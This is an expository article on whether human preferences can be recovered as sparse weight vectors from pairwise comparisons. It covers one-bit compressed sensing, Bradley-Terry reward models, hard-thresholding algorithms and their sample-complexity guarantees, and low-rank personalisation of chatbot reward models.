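# Can human preferences be recovered as sparse signals from pairwise comparisons?

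## Pairwise comparisons as one-bit measurements

Preference learning estimates what people value from the choices they make. It usually uses pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two options and picks one. Psychologists, economists and builders of recommender systems have worked with such data for decades, and AI companies now collect it to train chatbots. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, recovers a signal from far fewer measurements than the signal has entries, which is possible when nearly all of the entries are zero. If a person's judgement depends on only a few of the options' many properties, a small number of comparisons might likewise be enough to find out which properties matter to that person, and how much.

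### From a choice to a measurement

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's reactions to chatbot answers. A participant asked who the South African president was. One language model, Flan-T5-XXL, replied only "Jacob Zuma". Another, GPT-4, named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and recommended checking recent sources. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer.

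The two answers differ in correctness, length and whether they include a caveat. Each of these is an attribute, meaning a measurable property of an option. Subtracting the first answer's attributes from the second's gives the difference vector, x. The preference vector, w, holds the person's weight for each attribute. The weights below are invented, but the differences come from the real pair.

| Attribute | First answer | Second answer | Difference (x) | Weight (w) | Product |
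|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the right person (0 or 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Length, in tens of words | 0.2 | 3.3 | 3.1 | −0.2 | −0.62 |
| Ends with a caveat (0 or 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.50 |
| Total | | | | | 0.88 |

The total is the inner product of x and w, written ⟨x, w⟩. It is positive, so this person picks the second answer despite disliking its length and its caveat. In general, the person's choice is y = sign⟨x, w⟩, where +1 means the second answer and −1 means the first. The analyst knows x and sees y, but doesn't see the total, which is 0.88 here.

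We learn very little from one such answer. Somebody who just likes long replies would have made the same choice. But a person with the same weights except for a stronger dislike of length, −0.8 instead of −0.2, would have chosen "Jacob Zuma". In *As you like it*, Massimino and Davenport (2018) describe each comparison as a flat surface that cuts the space of possible people in two, with the answer placing the person on one side. Many comparisons narrow the person's position to a small region. Researchers accept so little information per answer because people compare options more easily and more accurately than they assign scores, as *An overview of low-rank matrix recovery from incomplete observations* (2016) notes.

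Three attributes are far too few in practice, since the analyst does not know beforehand which ones matter. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit for measuring the traits that human feedback encourages, covers verbosity, bold and italic text, politeness and formality, among others. Asking people what matters to them does not give a complete list either. The 1,396 PRISM participants said how much seven attributes mattered to them and then rated responses from 21 models. Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found that features outside the questionnaire, such as length, formatting and refusal language, were associated with the ratings at least as strongly as text-based proxies for those seven attributes. The number of attributes considered, d, therefore tends to be large.

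The model also assumes that more of an attribute is always better or always worse, which is false for length. Massimino and Davenport use the main alternative, the ideal-point model, in which each person has a favourite point in attribute space and picks whichever option is closer to it, so too much of an attribute can be as bad as too little. They show that this choice is also the sign of a linear measurement, except that the answer flips at a threshold that need not be zero. An analyst who prefers to keep the simple model can add squared length as another attribute, which increases d.

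### Inconsistent answers and reward models

A person who sees the same pair twice may choose differently the second time. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, allows for this by making the choice random:

P(second option wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−⟨x, w⟩ / s))

Here s is the noise level. With s = 1, the person in the table picks the second answer 71% of the time. A total of 0 would give 50%, and a total of 3 about 95%. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) study this setting in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* and point out that a comparison provides at most one bit of information. Often it provides much less. If the noise is much larger than the difference between the options, the answer is close to a coin toss and the analyst learns almost nothing about w.

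Chatbot developers use the same formula to train a reward model, a model that scores an AI system's outputs. Liu and colleagues describe the usual method. Annotators compare pairs of responses. Engineers take a pretrained language model and replace its final layer with one that returns a single number. They then adjust the parameters to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. Finally, they use the reward model to train the chatbot further, so that it learns to produce responses with higher scores.

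If the score is a weighted sum of the language model's internal features, this training is ordinary logistic regression on difference vectors. The attributes are then coordinates inside a network. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 of them and GPT-3 has 12,288, and they don't come with names like "length". *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) holds these features fixed to make the mathematics tractable. In InstructGPT, an early chatbot of this type, the features changed during training, so theorems about a fixed x apply only loosely to such systems.

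Comparisons also don't determine the absolute level of the scores, because adding 100 to every score leaves the differences between them unchanged. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility and recommends checks such as testing a reward model on comparisons not used in its training.

Real choices may not follow the Bradley-Terry model. A group might mostly prefer A to B, B to C and yet C to A, and no assignment of scores can reproduce this cycle. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that training then finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The result therefore depends partly on which pairs people were asked to compare.

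### Compressed sensing, and what the sign throws away

The founding papers of compressed sensing, by Donoho and by Candès, Romberg and Tao, are about twenty years old. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, explain the motive with a digital camera. The camera records a value for every pixel, then compression software converts the picture into a form where only a few coefficients matter and discards the rest. Measuring every pixel seems wasteful when so little is kept. In medical imaging, where each measurement takes scanning time, compressed sensing methods have in certain cases cut that time by a factor of six or more.

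The running example is a person whose judgement could depend on d = 1,000 attributes. Suppose for now that this person can report exact totals, such as 0.88. Each report is a linear equation in 1,000 unknown weights. Without further knowledge, the analyst needs 1,000 equations, because 999 still leave a whole line of solutions. Now suppose only k = 10 of the weights are nonzero. The weight vector is then 10-sparse, and its support is the set of ten attributes that matter. The analyst knows that the support is small but not which attributes are in it.

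Knowing that the vector is 10-sparse reduces the number of measurements needed. Two different 10-sparse vectors differ in at most 20 places, so the measurements only need to distinguish vectors that differ in up to 20 places. Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026), in *Compressive Sensing*, show that 2k measurements, here 20, are necessary for k-sparse vectors and, if well chosen, sufficient. But a direct search would have to check about 2.6 × 10²³ possible supports, and small errors in the reports could ruin the result.

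In practice, one looks for the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights. A drawing with two attributes shows why this works. All vectors with the same sum of absolute weights form a diamond whose corners lie on the axes. If the diamond grows until it touches the line of possible solutions, it usually touches at a corner, where one weight is exactly zero. A circle has no corners and therefore no such bias. When the data are noisy, statisticians add an L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of absolute weights, to whatever measure of fit they use. The method needs more than 20 measurements, though still far fewer than 1,000. The choice of measurements also matters, and mathematicians have proved recovery from the minimal number only for schemes that use random measurements. The smaller weights need not be exactly zero. Chou and colleagues expect real signals to be only approximately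 sparse, with a few large entries and many small ones, and the error of good methods is then proportional to the total size of the small entries.

A person choosing between two chatbot answers reports only "the second one", not the total of 0.88. One-bit compressed sensing, which Boufounos and Baraniuk introduced in 2008, recovers a sparse vector from only the signs of linear measurements. The scale of the vector is lost. Multiplying every weight in the table by ten raises the total to 8.8, which is still positive, and leaves the sign for every other pair unchanged too. Noise-free comparisons therefore can't separate a person who cares intensely from one who cares mildly in the same proportions, and only the direction of w is recoverable. *On the Role of Normalization in Binary Iterative Hard Thresholding* (Mazumdar and Mukherjee, 2026) traces this loss to the threshold at zero rather than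 to the use of a single bit. *One-Bit Compressive Sensing of Dictionary-Sparse Signals* (Baraniuk, Foucart and colleagues, 2016) recovers the magnitude by comparing each measurement with a known random threshold instead of zero.

Human inconsistency also provides information about the scale of a person's weights w. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person with larger weights contradicts earlier choices less often. However, the rate of contradiction determines w only relative to the noise level s, because doubling both leaves every choice probability unchanged.

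Observing only the sign also reduces the information each question provides. In the running example, twenty exact reports could in principle determine all of w. A yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit, and identifying one support among 2.6 × 10²³ takes 78 bits, so no procedure can identify the support of every such person with fewer than 78 comparisons, even if nobody makes a mistake.

### Sparse weights, sparse differences and few types of people

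In research on preferences, the word "sparse" describes several different things, and a result about one does not carry over to the others. In the running example, it describes one person's weights. Yao and colleagues give the example of a smartphone buyer who may look at price, camera quality and interface design but hardly care where the factory is.

The differences between two options can also be sparse. Two answers that are identical except for length and bold type have a difference vector with two nonzero entries, whatever the reader values. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2026) relies on this kind of sparsity. It describes how the two responses in a pair differ using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal representation as a few active features out of a larger set. Sparse differences don't show how many attributes an annotator cares about,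 but they do limit what can be learned from the comparisons. If no pair in a dataset differs in humour, the weight on humour stays unknown.

Finally, a population may contain few types of people. *A Non-parametric Approach to Modeling Choice with Limited Data* (Farias, Jagabathula and Shah, 2009) treats each customer as a complete ranking of the products and defines sparsity as the number of rankings that occur in the population. A population can be sparse in this sense even if each type weighs hundreds of attributes. Ten products can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, but the data are only fractions, such as the share of customers who prefer product i to product j. A good fit with few types is weak evidence that people fall into few types, because *Sparse Choice Models* (2010) proves that any distribution over rankings has a very sparse approximation that nearly matches the observed fractions.

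In reinforcement learning, "sparse reward" usually means reward that arrives rarely, for instance only at the end of a game. This meaning is unrelated to how many attributes the reward depends on.

### Direction, support and prediction

An analyst may want to find the direction of w, find its support, or predict new choices correctly, and success at one does not guarantee success at another. Massimino and Davenport remark that most work on ranking aims to order items correctly for each user and gives no guarantee about the underlying parameters.

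The running example shows that an estimate can do much better on one goal than on another. Suppose the ten weights are equal, difference vectors point in all directions equally often, and an estimate gets nine weights right but misses the tenth. The estimate then points about 18 degrees away from w and picks the wrong option in about 10% of noise-free comparisons. If the missed weight is only a tenth the size of the others, the support is still wrong by one attribute, but the angle shrinks to 2 degrees and the error rate to 1%. Correlated attributes can also let an estimate predict well with the wrong support. If long answers always carry caveats, an estimate that puts the weight on caveats predicts just as well as one that correctly puts it on length, until somebody writes a long answer without a caveat.

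Comparison accuracy is the easiest of these to check because it doesn't require knowing the true w, which nobody can look up for a real person. It is the share of new comparisons on which the estimate picks the same option as the person. Its maximum is below 100% and depends on how noisy the person's choices are. *VISTA* (2026) simulated diners who had two weights, for spicy and for vegetarian food, and chose inconsistently. Even a method that knew the true weights could reach only 66%, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the estimate of w is poor.

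All three goals assume something about the structure of human preferences, and researchers disagree about that structure. On the sparse view, a person's judgement depends on only a few attributes. *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons* (Canal, Massimino and colleagues, 2019) adopts the low-dimensional view, in which preferences lie in a space of few dimensions, but each dimension may combine many attributes. Others think that people's values include many considerations that all matter, so setting the small weights to zero discards things people care about. And if people form their preferences partly while answering, there may be no single w for the comparisons to measure.

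## The case for recovery: guarantees for sparse preferences

If a person's judgement depends on only 10 attributes out of 1,000, a few hundred answers can be enough to predict almost all of that person's choices. Several proofs support this. In each, the number of comparisons grows in proportion to k, the number of attributes that matter, but only with the logarithm of d, the number of attributes considered. Adding thousands of irrelevant attributes therefore requires relatively few extra comparisons.

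Most of these proofs assume Gaussian differences, meaning that each entry of a difference vector is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Differences between chatbot answers don't follow this distribution, and for some other distributions no method works. But the assumption lets researchers calculate exactly how well an estimator does.

### Averaging the answers

The simplest estimator is an average. For each comparison, subtract the attributes of the rejected option from those of the chosen one, then average the results over all n comparisons. In terms of difference vectors x and answers y, the estimate is

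ŵ = (1/n) (y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + yₙxₙ)

If a person likes accuracy but doesn't care about bold type, the options they choose will on average be more accurate than the ones they reject, and the differences in bold type will cancel out.

We can make this precise when the differences x are Gaussian. Noise-free answers don't reveal the length of w, so we can scale it to 1. Each x then splits into a part along w and a remainder r, so that x = gw + r, where g = ⟨x, w⟩ is the person's total. The answer y is the sign of g, so yx = |g|w + yr. Because r is independent of y and averages to zero, yr also averages to zero, while |g| averages √(2/π), about 0.80. The expected value of ŵ is therefore about 0.80w, which has the same direction as w.

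With a limited number of answers, ŵ also contains noise. *High-dimensional estimation with geometric constraints* (Plan, Vershynin and Yudovina, 2014) gives a formula for the expected squared size of this noise, which is (d − 0.64)/n when the answers are noise-free. Suppose the person in the running example has ten equal weights of 0.32 each and gives 500 answers. The squared size of the noise is then 2.0, compared with 0.64 for the signal, 0.80w, and the estimate is about 61 degrees from w. Under Gaussian differences, two weight vectors θ degrees apart disagree on a fraction θ/180 of comparisons, so this estimate agrees with the person on about 66% of new comparisons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

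Sparsity makes it possible to improve the estimate because the noise is spread over all 1,000 entries, while the signal is in only ten. The average for an irrelevant attribute is typically about 0.045 above or below zero, compared with about 0.25 for each relevant attribute. The analyst can keep the k largest entries of ŵ and set the rest to zero, a step called hard thresholding. If those are the ten relevant entries, most of the noise disappears and the agreement rises to about 95%.

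| Estimate | Answers | Angle to w | Agreement on new comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, all 1,000 entries | 500 | 61° | 66% |
| Average, only the right ten entries | 500 | 10° | 95% |
| Average, all 1,000 entries | 55,500 | 10° | 95% |

The last row gives the price of ignoring sparsity here, a factor of 111.

The ten entries kept aren't always the right ones. The largest of the 990 irrelevant averages is usually around 0.15 and the smallest of the ten relevant ones around 0.19, but in some datasets the irrelevant one is larger. Under a normal approximation, the chance of keeping exactly the right ten is about 86%. If one wrong attribute replaces a right one, agreement falls to roughly 87%, still far above 66%.

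Recovery is easier when the weights are equal. If the tenth weight were only a tenth the size of the others, its average would be about 0.03, well within the noise, and it would take about 16,000 answers for it to match the largest average among the irrelevant attributes. But missing such a small weight hardly affects predictions, and the method first finds the attributes that matter most for prediction.

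The averaging estimator also doesn't require a model of how people make mistakes. Plan and colleagues assume only that an answer depends on x through the total ⟨x, w⟩. Random errors then replace 0.80 with a smaller number, which weakens the signal but doesn't change its direction. Plan and colleagues prove that about k log(2d/k) comparisons are enough for any fixed accuracy. Beyond that, the estimation error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of answers, so halving it takes four times as many.

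### Binary iterative hard thresholding

The average gives the same weight to every answer, including the many that a rough estimate already predicts. Binary iterative hard thresholding learns only from the answers it gets wrong. Jacques, Laska, Boufounos and Baraniuk introduced it in *Robust 1-Bit Compressive Sensing via Binary Stable Embeddings of Sparse Vectors* (2011). The algorithm starts from any k-sparse vector of length 1 and repeats the following steps:

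1. Predict every answer from the current estimate, as sign⟨xᵢ, ŵ⟩.
2. Correct the estimate using the wrong predictions: ŵ ← ŵ + (√(2π)/2n) Σ (yᵢ − sign⟨xᵢ, ŵ⟩) xᵢ.
3. Keep the k largest entries and set the others to zero.
4. In the normalised version, rescale ŵ to length 1. The original version does this only once, at the very end.

In step 2, a correct prediction contributes nothing, because yᵢ and the predicted sign cancel. A wrong prediction adds or subtracts a multiple of xᵢ, which moves the estimate towards agreeing with the person's answer.

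The constant √(2π), about 2.5, follows from the expected value of x·sign⟨x, w⟩, which is √(2/π)w. Multiplying this by √(2π)/2 gives exactly w, and the same calculation for the current estimate gives ŵ if its length is 1. The expected correction is therefore w − ŵ, which takes the estimate to w in one step. Matsumoto and Mazumdar (2022), in *Binary Iterative Hard Thresholding Converges with Optimal Number of Measurements*, point out that a step size too far from √(2π) would break their proof that each round improves the estimate.

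With finite data the correction is noisy, but the noise falls as the estimate improves, because only mispredicted answers enter the correction. A better estimate mispredicts fewer answers, so later corrections contain fewer random terms. This is why the algorithm is not bound by the square-root law that limits the average.

### From k/e⁵ to k/e

The usual measure is the number of comparisons needed to reach an error of e, where e is the distance between ŵ and w after scaling both to length 1. An error of 0.1 means an angle of about 6 degrees between them and disagreement on about 3% of new comparisons.

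Even if the analyst already knows which k attributes matter, no method can recover a person's preferences to within error e from fewer than roughly k/e comparisons. Each comparison cuts the space of possible preferences in two, and n cuts through k dimensions create at most about (2.7n/k)ᵏ regions. About (1/e)ᵏ directions lie at least e apart, and the answers can distinguish two of these directions only if they lie in different regions. So n must be at least on the order of k/e. *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds on One-Bit Compressed Sensing of Approximately Sparse Signals* (2026) restates this limit for exactly sparse vectors.

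Jacques and colleagues showed that about k/e comparisons also contain enough information, but their proof relied on an exhaustive search through all supports. *One-bit compressed sensing by linear programming* (Plan and Vershynin, 2011) gave the first method with a guarantee that a computer can feasibly run. Of all the weights that reproduce every answer, the method picks those with the smallest sum of absolute values, while requiring the average size of the totals to be 1 so that the weights can't all be zero. The guarantee is uniform, meaning that with high probability a single random list of comparisons works for every person with sparse preferences. The guarantee requires k/e⁵ comparisons, again ignoring logarithms. For e = 0.1, 1/e⁵ is 100,000, while 1/e is 10. Plan and Vershynin expected that a better analysis would reduce the number of comparisons required.

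Binary iterative hard thresholding worked well in practice, and nobody could explain why. In 2013 Jacques, Degraux and De Vleeschouwer proved that its first round needs about k/e² comparisons, the same as averaging, but they didn't show that later rounds improve on the first. In 2021 Friedlander and colleagues proved the optimal dependence on e for the normalised version. However, their theorem applied only when the number of comparisons exceeded a minimum that included the term 24⁴⁸, which is more than 10⁶⁶.

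Matsumoto and Mazumdar closed this gap in 2022. They proved that the normalised algorithm needs about k/e comparisons, up to logarithmic factors, to reach a target error e. They also proved that it converges very quickly, with an error of order e^(1 − 2⁻ᵗ) after t rounds. For a target of 0.01, this gives errors of the order of 0.1 after one round, 0.03 after two and 0.018 after three.

This is best read as a statement about growth rates, because the constants are enormous. With the constants printed in the 2022 theorem, the running example would require about 62 million comparisons for an error of 0.1. The exact calculation for the thresholded average gives an error of about 0.17 with 500 comparisons. The real requirement is surely much lower than 62 million, because the theorem covers every person with sparse preferences and nearly every random list of comparisons, and its authors didn't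 try to make the constants small, but we can't determine how much lower from the proof.

The original algorithm, which does not rescale the estimate in every round, remained unexplained until July 2026, when Mazumdar and Mukherjee proved that it too needs only about k/e comparisons if the answers are noise-free. The proof was difficult because the estimate's length can drift, while the correction in step 2 depends only on the estimate's direction. If the estimate has length r and direction u, the expected correction is w − u, and the new estimate is ru + w − u. Mazumdar and Mukherjee compare this with rw, which points in the same direction as w, because comparing it with w seems to leave a permanent error of r − 1. The error relative to rw is (r − 1)(u − w), which shrinks as the direction improves. For e = 0.001, the guarantee takes effect after five rounds and lasts for at least another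 15,000.

A single flipped answer can destroy this stability, as Mazumdar and Mukherjee show with just one attribute. Suppose a person likes the attribute and answers every comparison accordingly, except for one slip. While the estimated weight is positive, the algorithm mispredicts only the slip, which lowers the weight by the same amount each round until it turns negative. The algorithm then mispredicts all the consistent answers, which push the weight back up, and the cycle repeats. The estimate keeps returning to the exact opposite of the truth, however many consistent answers there are. Rescaling prevents this as long as consistent answers are in the clear majority, because each round starts from +1 and one slip is too weak to push the weight below zero.

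The proof of endless oscillation covers only the one-attribute case, but in simulations with more attributes, the error also drops at first and later starts to oscillate. Even with flipped answers, the original algorithm passes through a good estimate early on, and an analyst who has a rough upper limit on the share of flipped answers can calculate when to stop. Since people do contradict themselves, the normalised version is the safer choice for preference data. It also doesn't require exact sparsity. Chen and Maleki (2026) proved in *Instance Optimal Sparse Recovery from Nonlinear Observations* that its error grows gradually as the weights depart from exact sparsity.

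### When people answer inconsistently

How random an answer is under the Bradley-Terry model depends on β, the length of w divided by the noise level s. At β = 0 each answer is a coin toss, and as β grows the answers approach the noise-free case. Hsu and Mazumdar (2024), in *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression*, worked out how many comparisons an error of e requires at each level of noise. They assumed Gaussian differences but not sparsity, and found three regimes:

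- d/(β²e²) if β is below about 1
- d/(βe²) if β is between about 1 and 1/e
- d/e if β is above about 1/e

These formulas omit constants and logarithms, and Hsu and Mazumdar proved lower bounds that match them up to such factors. The lower bounds also hold for sparse preferences, with k in place of d, because somebody who already knew the ten relevant attributes would still face the same estimation problem with d = 10. The table applies the formulas to the running example with e = 0.1. Its second column gives the share of answers that agree with the person's own weights.

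| β | Consistent answers | Comparisons, no sparsity | Comparisons, 10-sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 400,000 | 4,000 |
| 2 | 78% | 50,000 | 500 |
| 10 | 95% | 10,000 | 100 |

Only the ratios are meaningful here. Even the hundredfold saving is too optimistic, because the sparse formulas also leave out a logarithmic factor that reflects the search for the right attributes. This factor is about 7 for the two noisier rows.

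Comparing two people whose weight vectors are a distance e apart explains the change from e² to e. They differ only on close calls, which make up a share of comparisons proportional to e. Without noise, one such comparison is enough to tell which of them is answering, so about 1/e comparisons per dimension suffice. With noise, both people answer close calls almost at random, so the analyst has to detect a small difference in frequencies. As in an opinion poll, the number of answers this takes grows as 1/e².

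Until recently, no single efficient algorithm had been proved near-optimal across all three regimes. Averaging is optimal when answers are very noisy, and binary iterative hard thresholding is optimal when they are noise-free. Matsumoto and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning sparse generalized linear models with binary outcomes via iterative hard thresholding*, proved that the normalised version of the latter algorithm handles noise without modification and matches the sparse version of all three formulas, up to logarithmic factors.

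The algorithm also doesn't use the Bradley-Terry formula. The proof requires only that the probability of choosing an option rises with its total and that mistakes become rarer, at a suitable rate, as the total moves away from zero. The logistic and normal noise models both meet these conditions. This matters for preferences because nobody knows the exact shape of human error. An analyst who fits a logistic curve to people who don't follow it may get biased estimates, while this algorithm doesn't assume a particular curve.

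The results so far concern the direction of w, but inconsistent answers also carry information about its length, β. *Minimax Optimal Estimator and Improved Error Rate for the MLE* (Chen and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that for β of at least 1, the best achievable error in estimating β is of the order of √(β³/n), whatever the number of attributes. A larger β makes the direction easier to estimate, but it makes the length harder to estimate because a very consistent person gives few contradictory answers.

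Maximum likelihood, the standard method for fitting the Bradley-Terry model, appears to fall short of this optimum. Chen and Mazumdar present theoretical and numerical evidence that it overestimates the length by on the order of β²d/n. With 1,000 attributes, 10,000 answers and a true β of 2, the bias is about 0.4, so the fitted model would describe the person as noticeably more decisive than they are. They construct an estimator that removes the bias, but their results don't assume sparsity and they don't provide a sparse version. If the formula also held with k in place of d, which is only a guess, the bias in this example would be 0.004.

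### Theorems for a fixed list of comparisons

All the results above rely on Gaussian differences. Yao and colleagues instead treat the comparisons as a fixed list, which can come from any source. They assume that a person's utility is a sum of known attributes weighted by a vector w, that at most k entries of w are nonzero, and that the lengths of w and of the difference vectors are bounded. They also assume that the choice probabilities follow a known curve of a suitable shape, such as the Bradley-Terry curve.

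They measure error on the comparisons in the dataset. For each pair, take the estimated total, subtract the true total and square the result, then average over all pairs:

error = (1/n) Σ ⟨ŵ − w, xᵢ⟩²

Earlier work had established that the best achievable error without sparsity is on the order of d/n. Yao and colleagues prove that with sparsity it is on the order of k log(d/k)/n. In the running example, k log(d/k) is 10 ln(100), or about 46, while d is 1,000, so sparsity reduces the error by a factor of about 22, ignoring constants.

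The lower bound in this result is that no estimator can beat a rate of k log(d/k)/n for every k-sparse person. It holds when the comparisons vary in all d directions, k is at most d/8, and n exceeds a minimum. The upper bound comes from an estimator that achieves this rate by choosing the k-sparse vector that makes the observed answers most probable. Its proof requires that in any set of k to 2k attributes, none is an exact combination of the others in the data. But computing the estimate means searching through all supports again, so it serves only as a benchmark.

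The practical alternative is maximum likelihood with an L1 penalty, which is fast to compute and doesn't require knowing k. The penalty should shrink in proportion to 1/√n as answers accumulate. Yao and colleagues prove two guarantees for this method, a slow rate with no further conditions and a fast rate under a condition on how the attributes vary together. The table compares the guarantees for k = 10, d = 1,000 and n = 10,000, ignoring constants.

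| Estimator | Squared error | In the example | Condition on the comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, no sparsity | d/n | 0.100 | None |
| Search through all supports | k log(d/k)/n | 0.005 | No exact overlap among 2k attributes |
| L1 penalty, slow rate | √(k log d / n) | 0.083 | None |
| L1 penalty, fast rate | k log d / n | 0.007 | Restricted eigenvalue condition |

The fast rate is close to optimal, but the slow rate is barely better than ignoring sparsity and becomes worse beyond roughly 14,500 comparisons. If an analyst has that much data and can't verify the condition for the fast rate, these theorems don't guarantee that the penalty helps.

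The restricted eigenvalue condition concerns errors that lie mostly on k or fewer attributes. If we square the total that such an error produces on each comparison and average over the comparisons, the result must be at least half the error's squared length. This ensures that no such error is almost undetectable in the data. Strong correlations between attributes can violate the condition, for example if every long answer carries a caveat.

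The bound for the search through all supports also has a large constant, about 1,300 for the Bradley-Terry model with noise level 1 when w and every difference vector have length at most 1. Under these limits, setting every weight to zero already guarantees a squared error of at most 1. For the running example, the theorem improves on that guarantee only above roughly 63,000 comparisons, at 95% confidence. Like the 2022 theorem on hard thresholding, it establishes how the number of comparisons required grows with k and d, but not how many a real project should collect.

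Their error measure also ignores any direction in which the comparisons never vary. If no pair differs in humour, for example, even a huge weight on humour adds nothing to the error. Such directions always exist when there are fewer comparisons than attributes. With 500 comparisons and 1,000 attributes, there are at least 500 independent ones. A small error therefore means that the estimate reproduces the person's totals on pairs like those in the dataset, but not necessarily on a new pair that differs in some untested way. The fast-rate theorem also bounds the ordinary distance between ŵ and w, because its condition rules out the relevant errors that this measure would miss.

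The theorems also suggest that an analyst loses surprisingly little by observing only choices. Yao and colleagues note that their rates have the same order as those of classical compressed sensing, where the analyst sees noisy numerical measurements. Plan and colleagues similarly found that, for Gaussian differences, reducing very noisy measurements to signs loses only a constant factor. A person who could report "0.88" only with a large random error would tell the analyst little more than one who just says "the second one". If the person could report totals exactly, observing only choices would lose much more.

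### How new are these guarantees?

Yao and colleagues describe their 2025 paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning as, to the best of their knowledge, "the first to theoretically investigate sparsity in preference learning". Taken literally, this claim is too broad, because Farias, Jagabathula and Shah analysed sparse models of choice in 2009, although "sparse" there meant few customer types.

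Work on logistic regression poses the more serious challenge. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model amounts to logistic regression, so a theorem about sparse logistic regression also applies to sparse preferences, even if it was not stated in those terms. In *Robust 1-bit compressed sensing and sparse logistic regression*, Plan and Vershynin (2012) proved that about k log(2d/k) noisy one-bit answers are enough to estimate a k-sparse vector to a fixed accuracy. They estimate the vector by finding the one, within a suitable set, whose totals agree best with the answers. This method works without knowledge of the noise curve and even if nearly half of the answers are flipped at random. Unlike the theorems of Yao and colleagues, their result also covers approximately sparse vectors.

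Plan and Vershynin's bound on the squared error shrinks only with the square root of n, like the slow rate of the L1 penalty. In 2014, Plan and colleagues improved this to k log(2d/k)/n, the same order as the optimum that Yao and colleagues found, using the thresholded average, which takes very little compute. The central promise of sparse preference learning is that the number of comparisons grows with k log(d/k) instead of d, and this result was therefore available more than ten years earlier under the assumption of Gaussian differences.

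Yao and colleagues added theorems for a fixed list of comparisons, without assuming Gaussian differences, together with a matching lower bound and an analysis of the L1 penalty, which most practitioners would use. They also tested the penalty on reward models. The extension is useful because real preference data never have Gaussian differences, but it still requires assumptions about the data. Gaussian differences almost always satisfy the restricted eigenvalue condition once there are enough of them, whereas for a fixed list of comparisons someone has to check it. Checking it directly for 1,000 attributes would again mean going through an astronomical number of supports.

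## The view that preferences share a few dimensions without being sparse

Every guarantee for sparse preferences depends on the list of attributes the analyst starts with. The same person's choices can be described by one nonzero weight under one list and a thousand under another. The number of dimensions that a group's preferences occupy doesn't depend on the list in this way. Much recent work on personalising chatbots assumes that this number is small, without assuming sparsity.

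### One person, two lists of attributes

Suppose a person cares about accuracy and is indifferent to friendliness, so their weights are w = (1, 0). An analyst could describe the same answers using two other attributes, accuracy plus friendliness and accuracy minus friendliness, each divided by √2. The new axes lie at 45 degrees to the old ones. The person's weights are now (0.71, 0.71), and neither is zero.

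With d attributes, a suitable rotation R turns a preference vector w whose only nonzero entry is 1 into a vector whose d entries are all 1/√d, or about 0.03 when d = 1,000. If the analyst also rotates each difference vector x, the two preference vectors fit the person's choices equally well, because ⟨Rx, Rw⟩ = ⟨x, w⟩ for any rotation.

For estimation, however, the choice of list matters. Hard thresholding works with the first list but fails with the second, where all thousand weights are equally small. The L1 penalty has the same problem, because the sum of absolute weights rises from 1 to about 32. This matters for reward models, whose attributes are coordinates inside a network. There is no obvious reason why a preference for accurate answers should line up with one coordinate, and researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for a list in which it does.

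A single preference vector always spans one dimension, so calling preferences "low-dimensional" is informative only for a group of people. If the preference vectors of many people form the rows of a matrix, its rank r is the smallest number of directions from which every row can be built. Rotation doesn't change the rank.

Preferences can be sparse without sharing a few dimensions, and the reverse is also true. If 1,000 people each care about a single, different attribute, each person's preferences are 1-sparse, but the group's preferences span 1,000 dimensions. If everyone's preferences are instead a blend of the same two profiles, each with 1,000 nonzero weights, nobody's preferences are sparse, but the group's span only two dimensions. Both properties hold if everyone cares only about the same ten attributes.

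### Learning the shared directions from a crowd

In a low-dimensional group, person i has the preference vector wᵢ = Vaᵢ, where the columns of V are the r shared directions and aᵢ contains r numbers specific to that person. The total for a comparison is ⟨x, Vaᵢ⟩ = ⟨Vᵀx, aᵢ⟩, so once the analyst knows V, each comparison effectively has r attributes instead of d.

The number of answers needed from a new person is therefore proportional to r. With fewer than r comparisons, some combination of the r numbers remains untested. The formulas for noisy answers in the previous section apply with r in place of d. A 10-sparse person needs to give somewhat more answers than a member of a ten-dimensional group, because the analyst must still find which attributes matter to the sparse person, while the group's shared directions are already known from other people's answers.

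Estimating V from the whole group also adds few unknowns per person. V contains dr numbers, and each person adds r more. With d = 1,000, r = 10 and 1,000 people, there are 20,000 unknowns, or 20 per person, compared with 1,000 per person if the analyst treats everyone separately.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to chatbots. It starts from the 4,096 internal features of an existing reward model and learns a linear map that turns them into a few basic scores. Each person has non-negative weights on these scores, and the weights add up to 1. *LoRe* fits the map and everyone's weights together under the Bradley-Terry model. For a new person, it freezes the map and fits only the weights. The table shows comparison accuracy for new users.

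| Data | Answers per new user | One model for everyone | Shared dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, 643 new users | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts, 20 new users | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| 1,000 simulated new users, most diverse setting | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |

The simulated users are weighted mixtures of ten reward models, so they are low-dimensional by construction. The PRISM result is the most striking, but four yes-or-no answers can sort people who saw the same pairs into at most 16 groups. So either very few dimensions matter, or part of the gain comes from a better shared map, which would help even if nothing were known about the new person. Accuracy rose steadily as new users gave more answers, so the personal weights contribute something.

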